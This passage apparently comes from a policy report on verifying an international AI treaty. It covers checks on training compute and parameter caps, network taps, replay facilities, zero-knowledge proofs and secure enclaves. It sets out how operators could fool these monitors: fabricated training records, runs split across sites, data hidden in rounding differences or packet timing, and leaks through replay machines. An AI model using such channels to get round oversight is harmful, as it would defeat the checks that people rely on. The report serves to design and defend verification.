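The formula for detecting missing chips also works here. If a share *p* of the chips would reveal a violation, *n* random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors need about 3/p checks, or 300 if 1 per cent of the chips would reveal the violation and 3,000 if 0.1 per cent would. This number doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so 3,000 checks are enough for ten thousand chips or ten million.

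A larger fleet makes any one run harder to find, because the run occupies a smaller share of the chips. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and a developer secretly continues for another 10^25. Only fingerprints from this second part would prove a breach. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If the second part takes 30 days, it needs about 1,300 chips, or 0.013 per cent of the total, and about 95 per cent of those would save a fingerprint during the 30 days.

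Inspectors would need to make about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 230 inspectors could do the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 would require ten times as many checks and inspectors.

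Training for longer on fewer chips would hardly help a cheat, because inspectors would have more chances to find each chip. A state could divide a run among several companies, so Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all the world's chips as one fleet.

Owners could send the chosen chips to the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for American export controls, giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. Shavit's 232,000 checks would cover 2.3 per cent of the fleet each year, about five times that rate. A ceiling of 10^24 would raise the share to 23 per cent, which would be much more disruptive.

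### Can a training record be trusted?

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the usual approach is to repeat only parts of it. Shavit's scheme adapts proof-of-learning, a method that researchers proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the first, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the second. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the checker accepts the segment if

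(distance between repeated and recorded weights) ÷ (distance the weights moved) < tolerance

Other researchers soon showed that a cheat could fabricate records that passed the original proof-of-learning test, using less computation than honest training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trace the known attacks to the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the training data or its order. Proof-of-learning is also designed to catch only cheats who use less computation than the honest trainer did, and a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use twice as much.

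Choi and colleagues limit these freedoms by making the developer commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They also rely on a model being briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the data listed immediately before it, which the verifier can test on a small sample without retraining. In experiments with small language models, their methods caught all the published attacks on proof-of-learning, and the checks that needed the least computation added only 1.3 per cent to the run's total. But the verifier has to see the data and weights, and the methods are not provably secure.

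Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the memory-based test does not reliably detect extra data that the trainer left out of the record. This weakness is especially important for a compute cap because training on undeclared data takes undeclared computation, which the cap is meant to limit.

Liu and Sharma's method takes a fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimiser's working values at every update, then links the fingerprints in a chain that is hard to alter later. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. In tests, it almost always detected when the trainer had added, removed or replaced enough data to affect the model meaningfully. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. These tests used only two chips at a time. The fast version also relies on software on the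 trainer's machine and assumes that the trainer cannot alter it, which is risky if the trainer is a state.

Repeating the computation seems hard to avoid. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with statistical checks on very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. None of the statistical detectors it tested could tell honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Repeating random segments caught the fabrications about as often as the sampling formula predicts, with *p* as the fabricated share of the record. The developer has to commit to the record before the verifier chooses the segments, because otherwise the developer could make only those segments genuine. The full method includes a complete reference run by the verifier and costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, which would be unaffordable for a frontier model.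 The repeated segments account for little of that cost.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model that they aren't allowed to inspect. AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each of which covers a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The company records the numbers that enter and leave each block and gives the customer hashes of them. The largest models in the experiments had 14 billion parameters.

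The customer later chooses some blocks to check. A secure enclave, an isolated part of the company's processor, repeats them and reports only whether the results match. The enclave is too small to hold a whole large model, but it can hold one block. The weights stay hidden from the customer, which is a major advantage over the method of Choi and colleagues. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten at random gives about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false block.

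AFTUNE increased training time for the 14-billion-parameter model by 11 to 28 per cent, depending on block size, and stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. At the lower rate, a million examples would need about 87 TB. Jin and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the enclave. A cloud customer might reasonably accept that assumption, but a rival state would want much stronger evidence that the enclave is secure.

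### Accounting for the remaining time

Even a perfect training record covers only a declared run. To rule out others, the verifier can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. This is called compute accounting:

computation performed = chip-hours × maximum speed per hour × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice. It varies with the model, the software and the network, so the verifier will not know it exactly.

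Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips could perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time using 16-bit numbers. The operator declares runs that total 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 per cent of the maximum, and all the records are genuine. If the chips' average utilisation was 30 per cent, the declaration is complete. If it was 40 per cent, the chips performed another 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP that the operator did not declare, enough for seven runs at the draft treaty's ceiling. The verifier would need to know utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points to rule out even one such run.

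A ceiling of 10^26 would be much easier to verify, because this site couldn't reach it in 90 days even at full speed. The verifier would still have to rule out 8-bit training, which would raise the site's maximum to 1.5 × 10^26.

A verifier could also account for chip-hours directly. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Repeating part of a declared run on the same type of chip would show roughly how long the whole run should have taken. But if the verifier could account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours in the example, the other 5 per cent would still allow 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. An operator could also declare wastefully slow software so that its honest work would account for more hours.

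Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to large operations partly because methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Compute accounting therefore works better for a ceiling near the frontier than for the draft's much lower one.

### What cloud providers already know

Companies that rent out chips hold much of the information needed to check the size of a customer's training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers already record which machines each customer uses and for how long, for billing. These records would be very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify. A provider can estimate how much computation a customer could have done by multiplying the chips' maximum speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation.

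In one example, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The same calculation using the chip's full 16-bit speed gives about 38,000. A provider that investigated only customers with at least 60,000 chips could therefore miss runs above the threshold.

Many providers collect data on power use, network traffic and how busy each chip is. Network traffic is particularly useful because it can show which machines worked on the same job. Without it, a provider may not be able to tell one large run from a hundred small ones. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so they can estimate the size of a run but not check the model's architecture.

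Some AI companies own their data centres, so they have no outside provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, but each company would then be keeping records on itself. A verifier that doesn't trust the company would still need its own inspections or measurements.

### Checking a limit on parameters

A program can easily count the parameters in a file, but it is harder to show that the chips used that file and not a larger model.

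A server's memory puts a rough upper limit on the size of the model it can hold. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of fast memory, which could hold 320 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 1.28 trillion at half a byte. Full memory doesn't prove that the model is large, because the server also stores intermediate results and may hold several models.

Network traffic can give another estimate of model size, because each update in ordinary training is about as large as the model. An update of 810 GB could mean 405 billion parameters at two bytes each or 810 billion at one byte. Compressed or infrequent updates, as in SparseLoCo and DiLoCo, would make this estimate unreliable.

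Replay can give a more exact answer. The developer commits to the model's weights, and a trusted computer counts them and reruns some of the declared work to confirm that the weights produce the recorded results. With Shavit's scheme, the computer could also check that slices of weights from sampled chips match the committed weights.

The trusted computer would have to see the architecture, which developers usually want to keep secret. In a standard language model, the number of parameters is approximately

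12 × number of layers × width²

Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion parameters. A verifier who doesn't know the architecture can still estimate a model's size from the exact FLOP and token totals. If a run used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb for training FLOP gives about 70 billion parameters. A yes-or-no answer about whether the run stayed under the cap would reveal much less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that records from tamper-proof hardware could also support claims about architecture, but that hardware still has to be developed.

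A parameter cap must also define how to count the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. A cap of 100 billion would forbid it if all parameters counted, but allow it if only the active ones did. Training FLOP should be calculated from the active number. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

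A model's total parameter count is easier to verify than its active count because the total depends only on the model file. To check the active count, the verifier also has to know how the software selects parameters for each token, and the operator might change that setting later. A cap on active parameters alone would also let a developer keep making the model larger, as long as each token used only a small part of it.

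### What counts as one run?

A developer could try to evade a FLOP ceiling by declaring one long run as several shorter ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a known seed. Applied strictly, this rule would also forbid fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model.

A more flexible rule would require each record to identify its starting weights by their hash and include the computation that produced them. The fine-tuning records in AFTUNE already begin with a base model whose hash the provider has published. Suppose a base model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the developer makes two versions of it with another 3 × 10^23 each. Each version totals 9 × 10^23 FLOP, below the draft treaty's ceiling. If the developer then averages the two versions into one model, its total is 1.2 ×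 10^24 FLOP, counting the base model once, which is over the ceiling.

Checking the size of a training run works only if the verifier can see all its parts. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across several sites could let data centres with around 5,000 chips combine for one large run, so exempting such sites would be risky. A cloud customer could similarly divide a run between providers. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the total computation a customer uses and the rate of use, because a high rate can reveal part of a large run even when the total at one provider is below the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting divided runs also depends on each provider reliably recognising training on its own chips.

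Reinforcement learning raises the question of whether to count inference. If a developer keeps only one attempt in 16, generating all the attempts takes about 32 operations per parameter for each token kept, and training on that token takes another six. Counting only the training would understate the total by a factor of more than six. Shavit notes that it isn't obvious how a developer could commit to the data in advance when the model generates it during training.

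The same question arises with distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the output of a larger one. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating those tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes another 8 × 10^23, for a total of 1.1 × 10^24, just over the draft's ceiling. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's training computation.

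A stricter rule could also count the computation used to train the larger model. But the developer may not know that figure if another company made the model, and text collected from the web may come from many models that nobody can identify.

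## Can a verifier check models, data and code without reading them?

Most checks on the size of a training run depend on a computer that both sides trust to examine the developer's weights and data. Rival states have no such computer, so newer designs let each side use its own machines and compare the results, or replace the machines with mathematical proofs. Some of the parts have worked in laboratory tests, but no one has built a complete system.

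*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft published by MIRI, describes one such system. It is designed for a prover and a verifier that are hostile states with the world's best hackers, and it adds equipment to existing data centres instead of waiting for new AI chips. Cankaya doubts that checking totals, such as training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would be enough to expose secret AI development. The system therefore collects evidence of individual computations, which a verifier could use to check both coarse limits and fine-grained bans.

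### One request, from data centre to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question. The request reaches a pod of a few hundred chips through a monitored cable, the pod's only link to the outside. A network tap copies everything that passes through the cable, including other users' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. Without separating them, the tap calculates a hash for each group of packets (the small pieces in which networks carry data) and sends the verifier only the hashes.

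These hashes are commitments. The verifier can't reconstruct the traffic from them, but the operator can't change its records later without causing a mismatch. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator recalculates each hash to confirm that the tap sends only these hashes. The operator also keeps the original traffic and a manifest that describes each stretch of it, for example as the answer to a particular request.

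Nobody examines the request unless the verifier later selects its hash. If that happens, the check has six steps:

1. The verifier sends the randomly chosen hashes into a sealed facility inside the data centre, over a link that carries data only inwards.
2. The operator supplies the original data, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work.
3. At least three separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes.
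4. Each computer repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the record.
5. Each computer tests whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If the computers agree, the facility releases an answer in a format that both sides have approved. When there is no problem, the answer can be as short as the list of hashes checked.

An operator that can't supply data matching a hash fails the check. If the computers produce different results, nothing leaves the facility and the parties investigate.

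A replay that gives the wrong result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya warns that a cheating party could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that a verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would need to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

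As with chips and training records, a small random sample is enough to expose large-scale misreporting. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to evade future software as well as today's.

### Doing without a jointly trusted computer

Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The circuit's layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

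Cankaya therefore limits joint inspection to parts that contain no logic, such as fibre splitters and enclosures, and each side trusts only its own processors. A basic splitter is just two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can check under a microscope.

Even a state's own AI chips are too complex to secure completely. In the sealed facility, a simple trusted device would therefore pass the inputs to fast, untrusted chips but withhold the operator's declared result. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match because it would not have that result to copy.

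The tap needs similar protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit where traffic enters and leaves a site. Even if the traffic is hashed, an operator could hide messages in technical details such as the exact timing of packets, so the gateway overwrites these details with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Either side could also hide a message in numbers it chose itself, so each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

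The hashes could also reveal the operator's text to the verifier. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token plus predictable packaging, the verifier could hash every possible token and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover fewer than seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or calculating each hash over many packets.

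Storing the original traffic is affordable. In the worst-case estimate, 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second, and the format chatbots use to send replies adds about 200 bytes to each token. A year of this traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million GB). The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, and more efficient storage could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

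The gateway aims to stop the results of secret computation from leaving the site, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself. It works only if the site has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design in hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What taps would cost

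Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares three places where a verifier could install taps.

| Place | What passes the tap | What the tap could record | Cost relative to the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Requests, answers and administrators' commands | Everything | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, and models being loaded or saved | Probably hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
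| Network between chips | Intermediate results and updates to the model | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

The estimate for the site boundary assumes 200,000 chips and allows for 100 times the traffic that users' requests and answers would create. The equipment would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The $885,000 covers only materials, not guards, shielding or the sealed facility. The technology is already in commercial use. Germany's stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic.

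Boundary taps work best for inference, which needs little traffic between pods. Monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the internal networks.

Internal taps are becoming harder to install. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips with copper cables, whose signals an optical splitter can't copy. Tapping copper would need the manufacturer's cooperation and at least a year of preparation. Some of Google's pods hold more than 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without its traffic passing a tap between pods. The verifier would then have to rely on taps at the site boundary and on the storage network, where training data arrive and finished models leave.

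### Why identical computations can give different results

Replay is complicated because AI chips often appear to give different answers to the same calculation. They round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

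A chip splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). Different orders give slightly different results, which can occasionally change which token the model chooses.

A verifier could accept results that nearly match, but an operator could then hide information in the differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that even with a good statistical test, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

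Exact replay would close this gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran standard inference software on several types of Nvidia chip and found that results were identical to the last bit under the same conditions, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added partial results in whatever order they finished. Operators can avoid such software.

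For exact replay, the operator has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model is split across chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. In one test on part of a four-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip.

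Another solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. An early version reduced output by about 20 per cent, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version used for its V4 models.

Replay itself takes little computing power if the verifier checks only a sample. Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 requests, averaging 6,000 tokens each, to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Repeating them would take about three server processors, or at least 30 after allowing for the extra work of imitating a chip. Checking the sample would give the verifier a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1 per cent of its work.

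Rounding errors can even help the verifier. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the errors in the declared answers may change. This clue isn't always available, because batch size stopped affecting the results when the chips processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

The imitation program doesn't yet handle chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. It also covers only inference. Training software is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, though frontier developers already tend to prefer repeatable alternatives.

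### Whose machine should repeat the work?

If the verifier trusts the machine that performs the replay, it can establish exactly which program and weights produced an answer. Suppose the replay facility has 1 per cent of the site's computing power and uses ten times as much computation to repeat a piece of work as the original took. It can repeat one computation in 1,000, so an operator could expect to run about 1,000 false ones before a check caught one. Limiting the size of each computation would keep the total amount of false computation small.

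The drawback is that a machine built by the verifier would handle the operator's secrets and might leak them. Shielding and strict limits on output might reduce hidden leaks to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 250 years to leak, but a short description of a new algorithm could leak in seconds or minutes.

A machine that only the operator trusts avoids this risk, because the verifier sees only commitments. But the verifier then can't be sure which program is running. It can check only outward properties, such as how much data enters and leaves the machine, and how much computation the machine could have done in between.

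Cankaya's sealed facility gives the same data to both sides' machines and releases nothing until their outputs match. This prevents either machine from sending out a false verdict, but the operator still depends on the facility's isolation to keep the verifier's machine from leaking data.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes putting one side's machine inside an enclosure that the other side controls. Its test measures how well a permitted computation predicts the output. If the computation predicts almost every token, the output can carry little information about the results of undeclared work.

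### Lists of approved models

Replay on a machine the verifier trusts works particularly well with a list of approved models. A developer would submit a model for standard safety tests. If the model passed, the body that maintains the list would record hashes of its weights and of the software that runs it. The facility could then check whether a sampled answer came from a listed model, without showing the weights to the verifier's staff.

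Cankaya's example rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers would have to commit to every checkpoint during training and to the data used between checkpoints.

Checking whether a model's hash is on an approved list requires no judgement, although deciding which models to list does. But changing even one parameter changes the hash, so every fine-tuned version would need its own entry. A company that customises models for thousands of customers would therefore need a fast approval process.

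A list also can't show whether someone is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, since the facility would have to judge the content of the model's work as well as identify the model.

### Ruling out training without inspecting the program

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make replay useful even on a machine the verifier doesn't trust. A data centre's work is compartmentalised if the verifier can divide it into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and limited processing.

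Inference fits this description. The operator commits to the model's weights and code in advance, so only the user's text counts as input. A million tokens take about 2 MB, and repeating the computation takes relatively little work.

A frontier training run doesn't fit, because the finished model depends on all the training data. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens would require a million times as much text as a million-token prompt.

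A developer might try to divide the run into single training steps, each with only a little data. But every step starts from a partly trained model, which isn't covered by the original commitment and therefore counts as input. One of the paper's authors puts the size of this partly trained model at 10 to 20 TB for a large recent model, at least five million times the size of the prompt.

Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing frontier training, even if it used algorithms designed to evade them. The operator can run the replay on its own machine, because the verifier only needs to know that each computation stayed within the limits.

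The limits would be less effective against fine-tuning that changes few parameters, because only those changes would count as new input. Reinforcement learning would also be hard to limit, because generating the model's attempts would pass as ordinary inference. An agreement would need to restrict how often an operator could register updated weights to limit this kind of training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

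A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a sealed facility. The operator proves that it knows some hidden information *w* for which

C(x, w) = y

C is a calculation that both sides know, such as running a particular kind of model. The verifier may see the input *x* and the output *y*, while *w* can include the model's weights. The proof convinces the verifier that the equation holds without revealing *w*.

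Such proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving every request would be impossible at that speed, but Cankaya argues that proving a random sample could be feasible.

The table shows the results for a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can rule out violations above the stated share with 95 per cent confidence.

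| Chips making proofs | Proofs a day (13 billion parameters) | Violations ruled out above | For a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 2.7% | Not estimated |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

With 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the fleet, the operator could therefore show that less than 0.028 per cent of its requests broke the rules. That could still be nearly five million requests a day. Five million undeclared answers might be too few to train a frontier model, but far too many under a ban on help with weapons.

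The last column assumes that the time per proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests. A proof for a model 100 times larger would then take ten times as long. No one has shown that this pattern continues for models that large.

Longer texts also take longer to prove. The average request in Cankaya's replay example has 6,000 tokens, about three times as many as in the zkLLM test. If proving time grew in proportion to length, 100 chips could rule out only violations above about 0.08 per cent.

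A more serious objection is that proving a long answer could take too much computation. A model generates its answer one token at a time, so if the operator had to prove the processing of every token separately, a text of 10,000 tokens could take about 10,000 times as much computation as one token. To avoid this, the verifier could select a single token at random. The operator would commit to the model's stored intermediate results, then prove only the step that produced that token.

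This takes less computation but gives a cheat more room to hide information, because each step also produces about 30 KB of intermediate results. If a proof takes a million times as much computation as the original step, and the operator spends 0.1 per cent of its computing power on proofs, it can prove one step in a billion. A cheat could then expect to pass about 30 TB of hidden data before being caught, enough for 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The verifier would still need bandwidth limits or memory wipes to restrict what an operator could do with that data.

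Proof systems can also contain mistakes. Programmers have to translate the calculation into a set of equations, called a circuit. If they leave out a necessary equation, the operator may be able to prove a false statement without anything looking wrong. Programmers have made such errors before. The circuit is public, so both sides could examine it before using it. If they found a mistake later, the verifier could ask for new proofs of old work, because the original commitments would still be available.

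Rounding is another problem, because zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers. zkLLM proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which performs almost as well as the original but doesn't always give the same output. Imitating a chip's rounding inside the proof would solve this, but in an informal experiment with very small models, that took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

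Most of these systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture, which many developers keep secret. Researchers have built proofs that hide the architecture too, but only for a type of neural network used mainly for images.

Proofs about training could be even more useful, because they could show that a developer followed rules on data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to a dataset and to a policy on which data the run may use and how much of each kind. The system proves each training step, then combines the proofs into one that covers the whole run. The verifier can then check, without reading the data, that the run followed the policy. But if the policy relies on labels, someone still has to confirm that the labels are accurate.

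Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the approach could extend to frontier training runs. They want each proof to support claims about the computation used, the training method and the data filters, so one proof could cover both a FLOP cap and a ban on certain data. They also argue that states need a working method before they begin negotiations.

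### Security features inside the chips

Some processors can already provide evidence about the computations they run by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as the secure enclave in AFTUNE. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a TEE lets an outsider verify which code is running while the data stay private.

A TEE could show that an answer came from a particular model. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers this achievable soon because several cloud companies already have the necessary equipment, and it estimates that AI companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years. The main task is to build the feature into the services customers use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a feature.

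Training is harder because a frontier run uses thousands of chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the TEEs on AI chips did not support work spread over several chips as of April 2026, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE avoids this problem by training on ordinary chips and using the enclave only for checks.

In a proposed design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a second processor sealed in with the AI chip could both record the chip's work and restrict it, for example by blocking work that breaks an agreed rule. Taps and replay, by contrast, can only reveal a violation afterwards.

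Rival states have reasons not to rely on such features. A TEE signs its statements with secret keys, and China might suspect Nvidia of helping an American operator forge those statements. Attackers have repeatedly broken existing TEEs. FlexHEG's supporters hope to earn trust through open designs and factory inspections, but inspectors would still have to rule out sabotage too subtle to see. New chips would also take years to replace those already in use. For these reasons, Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building complex chips that two rival states could both trust.

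TEEs could interfere with network taps. If the keys that encrypt a data centre's traffic exist only inside TEEs, the operator can't decrypt the recorded traffic when the verifier challenges it. Cankaya expects such encryption to become more common, so an agreement that relied on taps would need rules for storing or releasing the keys.

These objections are weaker when a government checks companies under its own laws. An American regulator has less reason to fear that Nvidia would forge evidence for an American developer, and it could use TEEs without building a sealed facility at every site.

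## Can a ban on particular research or methods be verified?

Replaying a computation in a sealed facility can show which program a data centre ran, but to enforce a ban on research, someone must also decide whether the program belonged to a forbidden project. Much research also leaves little to replay, because a new algorithm can begin as an idea on paper and a few experiments on a handful of chips. A verifier has a fair chance of noticing a forbidden method in a large training run but would probably miss a small team that is still developing one.

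Writing the rule is hard too. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could pass every check on a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a risk test, and still pose the danger that the rule was meant to prevent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature given the state of the science. AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

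### What the draft treaty forbids

Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research because better algorithms would undermine its limits on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a verifier that must find every cluster of 1,000 chips today would have to find clusters of about 110 chips in two years and about 12 in four, which is fewer than the draft allows at an unmonitored site. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

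The restricted topics include better training methods, better chip designs, new ways to make AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning, which might need far less computation. States must not carry out, fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Research on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

That condition would be hard to apply because, for example, a faster way to train a model of protein structures might also speed up the training of a chatbot. The draft leaves such decisions to a division of the coalition's technical body, which would answer researchers' questions and move the boundary as the field changes.

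American nuclear law offers a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it, and officials decide where the boundary lies. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The precedent is also limited to a state's control over its own citizens, whom it can question and prosecute, while a foreign verifier can do neither.

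### Unfamiliar methods as evidence

The draft's list of approved training methods gives the verifier an indirect way to detect banned research. Inspectors examining a permitted run would compare its code with the list. Scher and colleagues treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of restricted research, because somebody must have developed it. Comparing code with a list also takes less judgement than deciding what a research project is for.

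An unfamiliar method would not prove a breach, however, because a researcher might have found it by accident or learned it from a country outside the agreement. The draft requires each state to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which would let honest researchers explain themselves before an inspector found the method.

The list also catches a method only when someone uses it in a monitored run. A state could develop better algorithms in small experiments, store them, and use them all after leaving the treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such a stock of unused progress a "software overhang". The overhang could cause a sudden burst of progress once large runs resumed, and a rival could steal the stored algorithms before then.

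### Witnesses, interviews and intelligence

A verifier has to rely mainly on people to detect the research itself. The estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do frontier research comes partly from published lists of contributors. The lists for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, add up to 2,708 names. Some companies don't publish a list, so Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000. The essential group may be only a few hundred, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

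Under the draft, each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and would be protected from retaliation, and states would offer them and their families asylum. Any contract that forbade them to report a violation would be void.

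The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on its size, and the formula for random inspections gives a rough estimate. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 300 people has a 95 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 5 per cent for a project with five people. But staff do not decide independently, and a government would choose them for loyalty. If each person's chance of reporting were only 0.1 per cent, the larger project's chance of exposure would fall to 26 per cent.

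Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and note that both have precedents. But they say it is unclear how effective either would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, although a third party would find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

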